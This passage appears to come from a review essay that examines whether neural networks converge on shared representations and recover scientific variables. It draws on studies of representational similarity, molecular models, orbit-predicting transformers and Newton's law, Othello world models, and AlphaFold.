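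### Scores that rise by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that common measures of similarity between networks' representations tend to rise with the size of the networks, even when the representations are unrelated.

The first problem is width, the length of a network's list of numbers. Suppose we give each of 1,024 items a random list. If the lists are very long, any two are almost perpendicular, so each item is similar only to itself. A second set of long random lists produces a similar table of similarities, with large numbers on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else, so the CKA between the two sets is high. In simulations with unrelated random data, CKA approached 0.8 out of 1. It also rose with width when Gröger and colleagues passed the same inputs through two unrelated random networks.

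A second problem is that deeper networks tend to get higher best-match scores by chance. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks should correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons to choose from, and two 40-layer networks give 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by randomly reassigning the captions to the pictures and repeating the entire analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers. They do this hundreds of times, then rescale the real score so that the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1. For example, if the real score is 0.40 and the 95th percentile is 0.30, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.14.

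They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 captioned pictures as Huh and colleagues. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its agreement with vision:

| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA (linear) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a standard small-sample correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
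| Mutual neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance would explain, on both global and local measures, but the tendency of global similarity to rise with capability largely disappeared. Similarity in which items were neighbours kept rising, but the distances to those neighbours did not match across models.

Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other. They say that this "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic version, since networks with the same global geometry would also have the same neighbours. But it is a much weaker claim than that networks share a model of reality. The correction also could lower the neighbour score only slightly, because the score expected by chance was only about 0.01. The score's survival after the shuffle shows that the agreement is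 real, but not how detailed it is.

### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

In a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, and many of them are not very close to it. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested in *Back into Plato's Cave* whether the agreement holds when closer neighbours are available. They kept the original 1,024 items as queries and searched for neighbours among a million captioned pictures, and then among 15 million.

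The neighbour score for a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. Each network found closer neighbours in the larger collections, but the two networks' neighbours differed. Given a photograph of a car, the vision network might find another car in the same pose, while the language model, given the photograph's caption, might find a caption about the same model of car.

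A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times above chance, and any fixed number of neighbours becomes a stricter test as the collection grows. The decisive comparison is therefore with two language models or two vision networks, which still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. The score between vision and language also stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours with the size of the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1%. The representations of pictures and captions therefore match in their broad categories but not in the arrangement within them. Koepke and colleagues argue that the local agreement Gröger and colleagues found is also only a match in broad categories, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 is a coarse test.

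The tendency of better language models to agree more with vision models also depended on the choice of k. It disappeared in the collection of a million items with k = 10 and came back when k covered the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original 1,024-item test on 55 language models, including recent ones. For four tests of knowledge and reasoning, they fitted a line relating the older models' scores to their agreement with vision models. This line predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than guessing the newer models' average. Agreement had levelled off while capability kept rising. On two measures closer to plain text prediction, the old trend partly continued, with R² values of 0.30 and 0.49.

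One defence of the Platonic hypothesis is that captions leave out some of what is in an image. Huh and colleagues had said that two networks can't fully converge if their data contain different information, and found that more detailed captions increased agreement. They give the examples of watching a total eclipse, which words may not capture, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to photograph.

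Koepke and colleagues tested this defence with captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language networks, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. At that point, the agreement was 83–92% of that between vision networks on CKA, which mostly reflects the broadest differences between items, but only 51–58% on a measure that compares the full ranking of distances. The finer structure wasn't noise, because it was very similar across language models and across vision networks. Even 500 words leave out much of a photograph, so missing information could still explain part of the gap. But the results fit better with their own conclusion, that the two kinds of network share coarse categories and organise the details differently. They describe vision and language as overlapping *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's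 term for the worlds that different kinds of animal perceive.

Phillip Isola, the senior member of the original team, discussed these objections with Koepke and colleagues, but his comments in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) predate both critiques. He said there that "the endeavor of science is to find the universals", and that differences between models explain less than what they have in common. Alexei Efros, a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave* who has advised three of the four original researchers, replied in the same article that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design. He said that most data do not, and that this is why people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue.

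Coarse agreement still gives Kaufmann's view some support. A vision network that never trained on captions groups pictures in a way that partly matches human categories such as "dog" and "car". But a few broad categories fall well short of the faithful representation he describes in his comment.

### Models of molecules and materials

Science is a better place to look for a shared representation, because different descriptions of a molecule can contain nearly the same information. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*. Some take a molecule as a line of text listing its atoms and bonds, some take the positions of its atoms in space, others work with proteins, and others are general-purpose language models.

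Models that read text and models that take atomic positions represented small molecules more similarly than vision and language models represent captioned pictures. For proteins, the similarity between sequence models and structure models was nearly twice as high as it was for small molecules. Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones had representations closer to the most accurate model's. The representations were also low-dimensional. About five numbers were enough to describe how they varied across a collection of small molecules, and about eight to ten were enough for collections of materials and larger molecules. These figures were similar across models with very different designs, which is good evidence for the compression claim.

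The MACE-OFF family of models didn't fit the trend. It predicted the energies of small molecules well, but its representations agreed only weakly with those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues think it found a solution that works only locally, and point out that a model from the main group did much better on a more varied set of molecules. The difference may come from the training data, since MACE-OFF trained on small molecules and most of the others trained on materials. Either way, a model can predict well on a particular kind of input without sharing the common representation.

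The results on unfamiliar inputs are stronger evidence against the idea that agreement between models is a sign of truth. Edamadaka and colleagues took models trained mostly on materials and gave them large molecules unlike their training data. The models' errors rose, and their representations became more alike on global measures. Nearly all the models produced representations that contained much the same information and lacked features needed to describe large molecules. But they agreed less about which inputs were close neighbours than they had on familiar materials.

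On familiar materials, models with the same training data resembled each other more than models with the same architecture did, but on the unfamiliar molecules, they grouped by architecture. The agreement therefore reflected the training data in the first case and the architecture's inductive biases in the second. In neither case had the models arrived at a representation that holds for matter in general.

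A study by Zhenzhu Li and Aron Walsh in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to connecting such agreement with human science. According to Kakar's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials*, they took seven models that simulate materials and described each atom by its similarity to a fixed set of reference atoms in particular surroundings. This placed all seven models in one space that preserved the trends of the periodic table. Chemists found those trends long before anyone trained a network, so the models match human knowledge as well as each other. But models of this kind learn from energies that researchers have computed with approximations to quantum theory, so their training data is similar and already incorporates known physics.

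### What agreement would prove

Suppose that future networks agreed perfectly. Huh and colleagues work out what they might be agreeing on, for an idealised world. They consider a contrastive network that learns to distinguish observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. With enough data, the best representation satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + a constant,

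where P(a, b) is how often a and b occur together. The logarithm is their pointwise mutual information. If dogs appear in 10% of scenes and leads in 5%, they would appear together in 0.5% of scenes by chance. If they actually do so in 4%, the ratio is 8 and the logarithm is about 2.1.

If we also assume that every event corresponds to exactly one picture and one sentence, then two pictures occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences. A network trained on pictures and one trained on sentences therefore end up with the same kernel. Huh and colleagues illustrate this with colours. They compared representations based on which colours occur near each other in photographs with representations based on which colour words occur together in text. Both roughly reproduced the layout of colours in human perception.

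On this account, separately trained networks converge on a table of which things tend to occur together. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) calls this a "statistical skeleton of reality" but objects to the Platonic reading of it, because the probability distribution behind the data is not itself a representation and so representations could not converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly distinguishes the modest claim that models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their data from the claim that they are recovering the structure of reality. Defending the second claim requires a criterion for what a representation is about, since without one it is easy to mistake a spurious correlation for a representation.

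Separately trained networks could arrive at the same kernel, meaning the same similarities between inputs, without using the same variables as scientific models. This is because rotating a representation doesn't change its kernel. For example, one network could represent pupils by quantitative and verbal ability, and another by general ability and verbal tilt (how far verbal ability exceeds quantitative ability), and both would give the same similarities between pupils. A table of co-occurrences also leaves out which events cause which.

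The agreement also has possible explanations that don't require networks to find the structure of the world. Many of the models were trained on overlapping parts of the internet, and Koepke and colleagues say that this alone is reason to expect broad categories to match. People chose what to photograph and what to write about it, so a vision network and a language model can reflect the same human interests even if they have no training data in common. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers tend to build systems that imitate human reasoning, and that designs succeed partly because they suit the available computer chips. The choice of test items matters too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the model and the data fed into it, so the models and their capacity are unlikely to explain the agreement by themselves.

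Networks may still agree because they have found real structure. Their shared data and biases may reflect the world, and the periodic trends in the materials models surely do. But agreement between networks does not show that they agree with science. Medieval astronomers agreed about Ptolemy's epicycles because they had all learned from Ptolemy, and they could never have found the mistake by comparing notes.

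## Does a network that predicts planetary orbits learn Newton's law?

Researchers can also compare a network's variables directly with those of science, instead of with another network's. Planetary orbits suit this because physicists have two good descriptions of them. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that acts between any two bodies:

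F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between the bodies and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses predict where a planet will be. Newton's force also explains tides and falling apples.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits learns Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens to predict the next position.

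The network predicted orbits in new solar systems very accurately, with an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the last position, and a hundred steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

### Judging a network by its guesses

To find out which variables the network used to make these predictions, Vafa and colleagues gave it new tasks with very few examples and looked at how it predicted the rest. Every learner has an inductive bias, a tendency to generalise from limited data in some ways rather than others. The researchers reasoned that a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should generalise as a physicist would. They call the method an inductive bias probe, although, unlike ordinary probes, it doesn't read the network's internal numbers.

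The method is easiest to follow in the simplest case, the lattice. A walker starts at the left end of a row of five squares, and each token records whether the walker moves left, moves right or stays put. The walker's current square alone determines which moves are possible next, so that square is the state. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on the second square.

After a network has trained on such sequences, the researchers label each square 0 or 1 at random. They fine-tune the network (train it a little further) on 100 sequences with the labels of the squares where they end, and then ask it to label other sequences. They repeat this 100 times with new labels, always starting from the original network, and calculate two scores:

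- Respecting state (R-IB) measures how consistently the network gives the same label to sequences that end on the same square.
- Distinguishing state (D-IB) measures how far it avoids giving matching labels to sequences that end on different squares.

Both scores range from 0 to 1, where 0 means the guesses carry no information about the state. A network that labelled everything 1 would score perfectly on respecting state but fail at distinguishing it.

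The state of an orbit is a list of numbers (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities), so Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit network on 100 small data sets in which the answer was a linear function of those numbers. They compared the network's answers with those of an oracle, a model given the true state, and the match was poor. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

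### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself. In our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the recorded moments, and its predictions for the other moments were poor. They then used 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the predicted strength of the force. They ran the search on five samples of predictions and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance, and another made it proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search on the oracle's predictions returned Newton's law all five times.

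The oracle used no physics beyond the state. It predicted from the two known cases whose true states were closest to the new one, much like the smoothing DeLong describes. Smoothing was enough to recover the law of gravity, provided that similarity was measured by mass, position and velocity. The network had 109 million parameters and a great deal of training, but it had learned the wrong similarities for this task.

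Vafa and colleagues say the network behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. The evidence for that is weaker, because all five formulas summarise the predictions of a single fine-tuned network. The search could use sines, cosines and exponentials, and it returns its best formula however erratic the predictions are. We would therefore expect five unrelated formulas if the network's predictions followed no short formula.

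The masses also complicate the comparison. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but nobody could work out that mass from the positions, because it has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier star. The oracle, unlike the network, had the masses. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by showing the network two true forces from each test system, since the masses are fixed within a system and only the distance changes. In the solar-system test they also scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses, and the network still failed. It failed again when they trained it on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion reveals something about both masses.

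They tried a small version of the test on three general language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model saw 450 positions from a simulated orbit and the true force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

### Othello boards inside a network

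Earlier studies of the board game Othello had suggested that networks do recover the state behind a sequence. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million random games, written only as lists of the squares played. On new games, only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal moves. Memory can't explain this, because the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02% when they removed from the training data every game that began with one particular move out of the four possible openings.

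A nonlinear probe read the contents of the squares from the network's internal numbers with an error of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Linear probes had errors above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the linear probes did badly because of the human variable they were trained to identify, which was whether a disc was black or white. A linear probe trained to identify discs as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, was right for 99.6% of squares. This description suits the task better because the same rule then covers both players.

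In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checked how much of the board state a probe could get from the moves alone. A baseline that used who had placed each disc, but ignored colour changes, reached 80% accuracy on black and white, better than the linear probe's 74%. On "mine" and "yours", the baseline reached 81% and the linear probe 99%. The network had therefore computed the effect of the captures, but a linear probe could recover the result only when the discs were labelled "mine" and "yours".

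The network also uses the board to predict moves. Li and colleagues altered its internal numbers to change the probe's output for one disc, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction.

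Other networks seem to do something similar. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that their board features were highly similar. But such networks don't choose moves using the board alone. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, their network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. By then most empty squares are becoming legal, so a shortcut may be enough. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the probability the network gives to illegal moves rises as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% by move 58. It also cites a 2024 finding by Vafa's group that a network trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening and reject the same move after another opening that led to the same board.

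### Grouping boards by their legal moves

The Othello networks that Vafa and colleagues trained in 2025 also chose legal moves more than 99% of the time, but their inductive bias scores were modest:

| Network | Lattice: respects state | Lattice: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
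| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

On Othello, training on millions of games left the transformer no better at respecting the state than a network that started from random numbers, and worse at distinguishing different states. On the lattice, the transformer did worse than the LSTM and the other recurrent networks tested. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a running summary, as a person would to keep track of the walker. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (2026) argues that this makes tracking a state natural for recurrent networks, and reports that transformers need significantly more data to learn it for sequences of many different lengths.

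Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by which moves are legal next. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and telling them apart is then less useful for predicting the next move. The Othello transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when they allowed the same moves and 0.63 when they didn't. All five kinds of network showed a gap in this direction, both on Othello and on the lattice. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often made mistakes, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one.

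The networks must have kept some information beyond which moves are legal next. On the lattice, the three middle squares all allow every move, but a network that couldn't tell them apart at all would soon predict a move off the end of the row, and these networks' top predictions there were always legal. The results also fit with the earlier probes, because a network can represent the board and use it to predict moves without relying on it when it has to generalise from a hundred examples of a new task.

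The Othello test may also be too harsh. Vafa and colleagues gave each board a random label, so two boards that differ by one disc were as likely to have different labels as two that have little in common. A network that represented every square perfectly would still tend to give nearly identical boards the same label, and many of the test boards were similar because they all came from the first ten moves of 210 closely related openings. The failure to respect state is harder to explain this way, because that test compares identical boards.

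A fairer comparison uses sensible questions about the board, such as which colour has more discs. After fine-tuning, the transformer trained on moves answered this question correctly 96% of the time, compared with 75% for an untrained one, so it had learned something useful from predicting moves. Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better inductive bias scores did better on three such questions, but they give the correlations without their signs. Recalculating them from the published scores of all ten networks gives the same sizes, from 0.48 to 0.96 for accuracy, but shows that accuracy falls as the combined score rises. Much of this negative correlation comes from one untrained recurrent network, which had by far the highest combined score because it rarely gave different boards the same label. The comparison is therefore no evidence for the tracking claim, that networks perform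 better as their variables get closer to ours.

### Seven thousand unrelated bins

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to three choices in how Vafa and colleagues had set up the problem. The first was the use of bins as tokens. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers that starts out random, so two neighbouring bins, separated by 0.014 of the earth's distance from the sun, are at first as unrelated as two bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from data that they are close, which matters because the force of gravity depends on distance.

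In the trained network that Vafa and colleagues released, the best linear map from these lists to the true coordinate had an R² of 0.86. The map separated one side of the solar system from the other, but it turned the points along a circular orbit into four fuzzy clouds. The network may have encoded the coordinate more accurately in a nonlinear form, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and its accurate predictions suggest that it could distinguish the bins well enough to make them.

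Liu and colleagues then trained smaller transformers on simple waves to see what produces a good map. The unexplained share of the variation was roughly

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33),

where D is the number of training tokens and V is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore makes the error about 2.5 times larger, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to make up for this. With 7,000 bins and much larger data sets, extra data helped less than the formula implies, while cutting the number of bins to 128 helped a great deal.

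An alternative to bins is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors build up when the network predicts a whole orbit. Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next, and eventually the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. Bins limit this build-up because they restrict every prediction to a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues solved the problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every size of data set they tried.

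### Two past positions or a hundred

Even with these changes, the network didn't learn to calculate forces precisely. The last change was to limit how many past positions it could see. Newton's law gives a planet's acceleration, and two recent positions are enough to turn this into a prediction. If r(t) is the planet's position at time t and Δt is a short interval, then approximately

r(t + Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² × acceleration.

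The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Earlier positions add no information if the two latest are exact.

Liu and colleagues trained networks that could see between 2 and 100 past positions, and used linear probes to look for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse:

| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for ellipse parameters |
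|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The change between the two was gradual. They conclude that the network that sees a short stretch of the path calculates as Newton did, while the one that sees a long stretch fits an ellipse to the whole path and predicts the next positions along it, as Kepler might have.

The network that used many points also made better predictions, because it could average out small errors, while the other network depended on only two points. Choosing the more accurate network would have meant choosing Kepler's ellipses, so improving predictions on this task doesn't lead towards Newton's law.

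Liu and colleagues used only probes, taking the best score from any layer, and didn't change the internal numbers to check whether the network uses them. An R² of 0.9 is also high for variables that a network supposedly isn't using. Both networks evidently hold a good deal of information about both descriptions, but they differ in how precisely a linear probe can read each.

The test was also easier than the original one. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, so the acceleration depends only on where the planet is. Vafa and colleagues simulated stars with masses from half to five times the sun's. It takes at least three of the planet's positions to work out how strongly a star of unknown mass pulls. Limiting the network to two positions therefore makes Newton's force appear in the network only if the star's mass is no longer a hidden variable.

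*JEPA-Anything* (2026) trained another kind of network to predict simulated orbits and compared the frequencies in its internal numbers with the sizes of the orbits. The frequencies were proportional to orbit size to the power −1.4991, almost exactly the −1.5 of Kepler's third law. But the data already follow this law, so any model that tracks how often each planet goes round will follow it too, once a person matches its frequencies to the right sizes.

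### One orbit, two descriptions

If a network has Kepler's variables, has it failed to find the structure of the solar system? Take a planet whose closest distance to its star is 1 and whose speed there is 1.2, in units where the star's mass times G is 1. Newton's mechanics give the length and shape of its ellipse. The planet's energy per unit of mass is

1.2²/2 − 1/1 = −0.28.

The semi-major axis, half the ellipse's longest diameter, is 1/(2 × 0.28) = 1.79. The eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and approaches 1 for a very long ellipse, is 1 − 1/1.79 = 0.44. Conversely, these two values give a closest distance of 1.79 × (1 − 0.44) = 1 and a squared speed there of 2/1 − 1/1.79 = 1.44, which gives back the speed of 1.2.

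| | At the closest point | Half an orbit later |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 | 2.57 |
| Speed | 1.2 | 0.47 |
| Force per unit of mass | 1 | 0.15 |
| Semi-major axis | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Eccentricity | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The distance, speed and force change along the orbit, while the two numbers that give the ellipse's size and shape stay the same. It takes four numbers to give a planet's position and velocity in a plane. It also takes four to describe the planet's orbit and where it is on it: the ellipse's size, shape and orientation, and the planet's place along it, provided we also know which way the planet is going. The two descriptions contain the same information.

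Kepler's and Newton's descriptions are both human science, so a network with Kepler's variables supports the shared-variables claim. Kaufmann's phrase "or equivalent ones" would cover Newton's variables too. But the conversion from Kepler's variables to Newton's isn't linear, and most researchers allow only linear maps, so by their standard the same network would fail to match Newton. "It didn't find Newton's law" can therefore simply mean that the network stores the information in a form from which force is hard to read.

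The same problem affects the inductive bias probe. Vafa and colleagues say that their method doesn't depend on which of several equivalent forms a network uses. This is true of the lattice test, which checks only whether two sequences end on the same square, but not of the orbit test, where the new tasks were linear functions of masses, positions and velocities. Many of these functions are complicated when written in terms of ellipses, so a network that described orbits as ellipses could score badly even if it represented the state perfectly.

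The training data gave the network no reason to learn Newton's law either. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other and computed each path by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. Every path was an exact ellipse, so learning about forces would not have improved the network's predictions. We don't know whether it learned ellipses instead, because Liu and colleagues looked for ellipse parameters only in their own networks. It might also have learned neither. Networks trained on video of moving objects have found usable variables that physicists can't name.

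### What force adds

The two descriptions stop being equivalent when something disturbs the orbit. If a spacecraft on the orbit above fires its engine at the closest point and slows from 1.2 to 1.1, its new ellipse has a semi-major axis of 1.27 and an eccentricity of 0.21. A network that fits one ellipse to the last hundred positions would mix the old orbit with the new one until all hundred came from after the burn. A network that calculates the force from two positions would be right again as soon as both came from after the burn, because the force at a given place hasn't changed.

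Similarly, if a second star passes by, we can add its force to that of the first, but we can't add two ellipses in this way. Forces are more useful here because they describe what causes the motion. This fits Richens and Everitt's theorem that only an agent with an accurate causal model can keep making good decisions after every kind of change. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Newton's variables would also work in situations far from its training data, but they didn't test their networks on such situations.

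A network can also do well on a task with a poor model of causes. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied three kinds of agent that learn to predict the results of their own actions in simple physics tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum or balancing a pole on a cart. They compared each agent's predictions of its future internal state with the state it later derived from what it observed. Agents could get high rewards even though these predictions went wrong within a few steps, particularly when they learned from images, from which they estimated velocities badly. In one kind of agent, the researchers removed the parts trained on reward and made it plan with its predictions alone. Performance on the pendulum and the cart then fell sharply for the agents that had learned from images, because the removed parts had been making up for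 a bad model of the motion.

### Recovering the law by building in mechanics

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues recovered Newton's law with a network three years before Vafa and colleagues published their results. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), they used the real positions of the sun, the planets and their larger moons, 31 bodies in all, recorded every half hour over 30 years. Their network had a very different design from a transformer. It calculated an interaction from the displacement between each pair of bodies, added up the interactions on each body, and divided the total by a single adjustable number for that body to predict its acceleration.

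This design includes two of Newton's three laws of motion. Dividing the force by one number per body to get its acceleration applies the second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, so the number can only act as a mass. Lemos and colleagues also made the forces between two bodies equal and opposite, which is the third law. They rotated the data at random during training so that no direction in space was special, and used logarithms of distances because distances vary so widely. The network still had to learn the masses and how the force depends on them and on distance.

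Symbolic regression on the learned interaction then tested more than a hundred million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law of gravitation. The network's learned masses were off by about 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's interaction with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to about 1.6%. The largest errors were for bodies such as Mercury, Venus and some small moons, which affect the motion of other bodies so little that their masses are hard to infer from the data.

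Lemos and colleagues say that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions of this kind. Their assumptions were much stronger than those of Liu and colleagues, who never told the network that masses or forces exist. But Liu and colleagues' choice of two past positions also depends on physics. It works because Newton's law concerns acceleration. A researcher who didn't know that would have had no reason to prefer two positions to a hundred, especially since a hundred gave better predictions.

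These experiments support only part of Kaufmann's explanation. A network can reach variables that physicists use, but which ones it reaches depends on which data its designers give it and how they represent those data. Training for accurate prediction was not enough to produce Newton's variables. The formula that Lemos and colleagues extracted from their network predicted the orbits better than the network itself did. The network's predicted orbits drifted away from the real ones after several months. The network is also accurate only for inputs like its training data, while the formula applies to the motion of galaxies as well.

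## Have networks in biology, weather and mathematics rediscovered known variables?

Newton's law is short enough to compare directly with a formula extracted from a network. Proteins and weather also obey known physics, but the calculations are so slow or difficult that people use networks to help. Researchers usually test such a network by changing its input in a way whose physical effect they can work out, then checking whether the prediction changes to match. In mathematics, they can sometimes identify the whole method a small network uses by examining its internal calculations.

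### Does AlphaFold use energy or family resemblance?

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Physicists describe this folding using free energy, which is usually lowest in the shape the chain settles into. Biologists can also infer the shape from evolution. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often favours a matching mutation in the other, so the two positions tend to vary together across related proteins. To find such pairs, biologists line up the related sequences in a table called a multiple sequence alignment. AlphaFold 2, the DeepMind network that brought predicted shapes close to experimental accuracy, takes an alignment as part of its input and is much less accurate without one.

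Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold has learned an approximate energy function in addition to using evolutionary statistics. A protein has so many possible shapes that finding the right one would be very hard even with a perfect energy function. In their view, AlphaFold needs the alignment of related protein sequences mainly to find the right region to search.

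They tested this on 133 proteins, each with thousands of candidate shapes, by giving AlphaFold the protein's sequence and one candidate, with no related sequences. They removed the candidate's amino acid sequence and most of its side chains, because AlphaFold became overconfident when the candidate's sequence matched the target's. They scored each candidate by multiplying two of AlphaFold's confidence measures by the similarity between the candidate and the shape AlphaFold returned.

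The scores ranked the candidates very well. Their average rank correlation with the candidates' true quality was 0.925, compared with 0.831 for a leading network built for this task and 0.760 for the hand-designed energy function in the program Rosetta. But AlphaFold couldn't find good shapes by itself. When it had neither an alignment nor a candidate, its predictions scored only 0.408 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

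This is strong evidence that AlphaFold 2 has learned which shapes suit which sequences. But Roney and Ovchinnikov use "energy" loosely, for any function that has its best value near the true shape and tracks how likely the protein is to adopt a given shape. Good rankings don't show that the function is a sum of physical forces. Testing that requires changing a protein in ways that alter the physics but leave it looking much like its relatives.

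Cells sometimes make such changes themselves, by producing a protein with a piece missing. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, collected 18 cases where the missing piece comes from the middle of a folded region. One is a version of myoglobin that lacks two of its helices. AlphaFold 2 and two other programs predicted that the rest would keep its usual shape to within about one ångström, roughly the width of an atom. That shape would expose water-repelling amino acids that the helices normally cover, so the protein would more likely unfold. However, nobody has measured the structures of these shortened proteins.

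Mutations give a similar result. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reported that predicted shapes barely change when researchers make amino acid substitutions that should destabilise the protein. Feldman and Skolnick (2026), in *AlphaInterp*, repeated the test on AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, with 400 proteins whose structures became public after its training data ended. The predictions stayed much the same until the researchers had replaced more than 40% of the amino acids, whereas an energy function should respond to far fewer substitutions.

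Feldman and Skolnick also ran AlphaFold 3 without alignments, and its average score fell from 0.94 to 0.54. This drop alone doesn't count against Roney and Ovchinnikov, who expect the search to fail without an alignment. Adding ten randomly chosen relatives of the protein brought accuracy close to that of the full alignment, while ten near-copies hardly helped and sequences from unrelated proteins didn't help at all. Feldman and Skolnick conclude that AlphaFold 3 works much like an advanced fold-recognition system, which matches a sequence to a familiar kind of shape. The two results are compatible if AlphaFold can score how well a sequence suits a shape but the alignment overrides that score.

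Evidence from inside AlphaFold 3 supports the compression claim more than the shared-variables claim. When Feldman and Skolnick averaged the network's representation of amino acid pairs over each protein, 17 directions accounted for 95% of the variation between proteins. Linear probes were less successful at recovering quantities that biologists use. The R² for the distance between two amino acids rose from 0.31 early in the network to 0.47 at the end, but for an amino acid's exposure to water it reached only 0.09. The network may represent these quantities in a nonlinear form.

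The researchers also copied the internal numbers from a nearly perfect prediction into the network while it processed proteins it predicted badly. The network then predicted the distances between amino acids with much more certainty, even though these proteins were unrelated to the first. The internal numbers therefore control how certain the network is, but it can be certain without having the right shape for the protein.

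### What a protein language model stores

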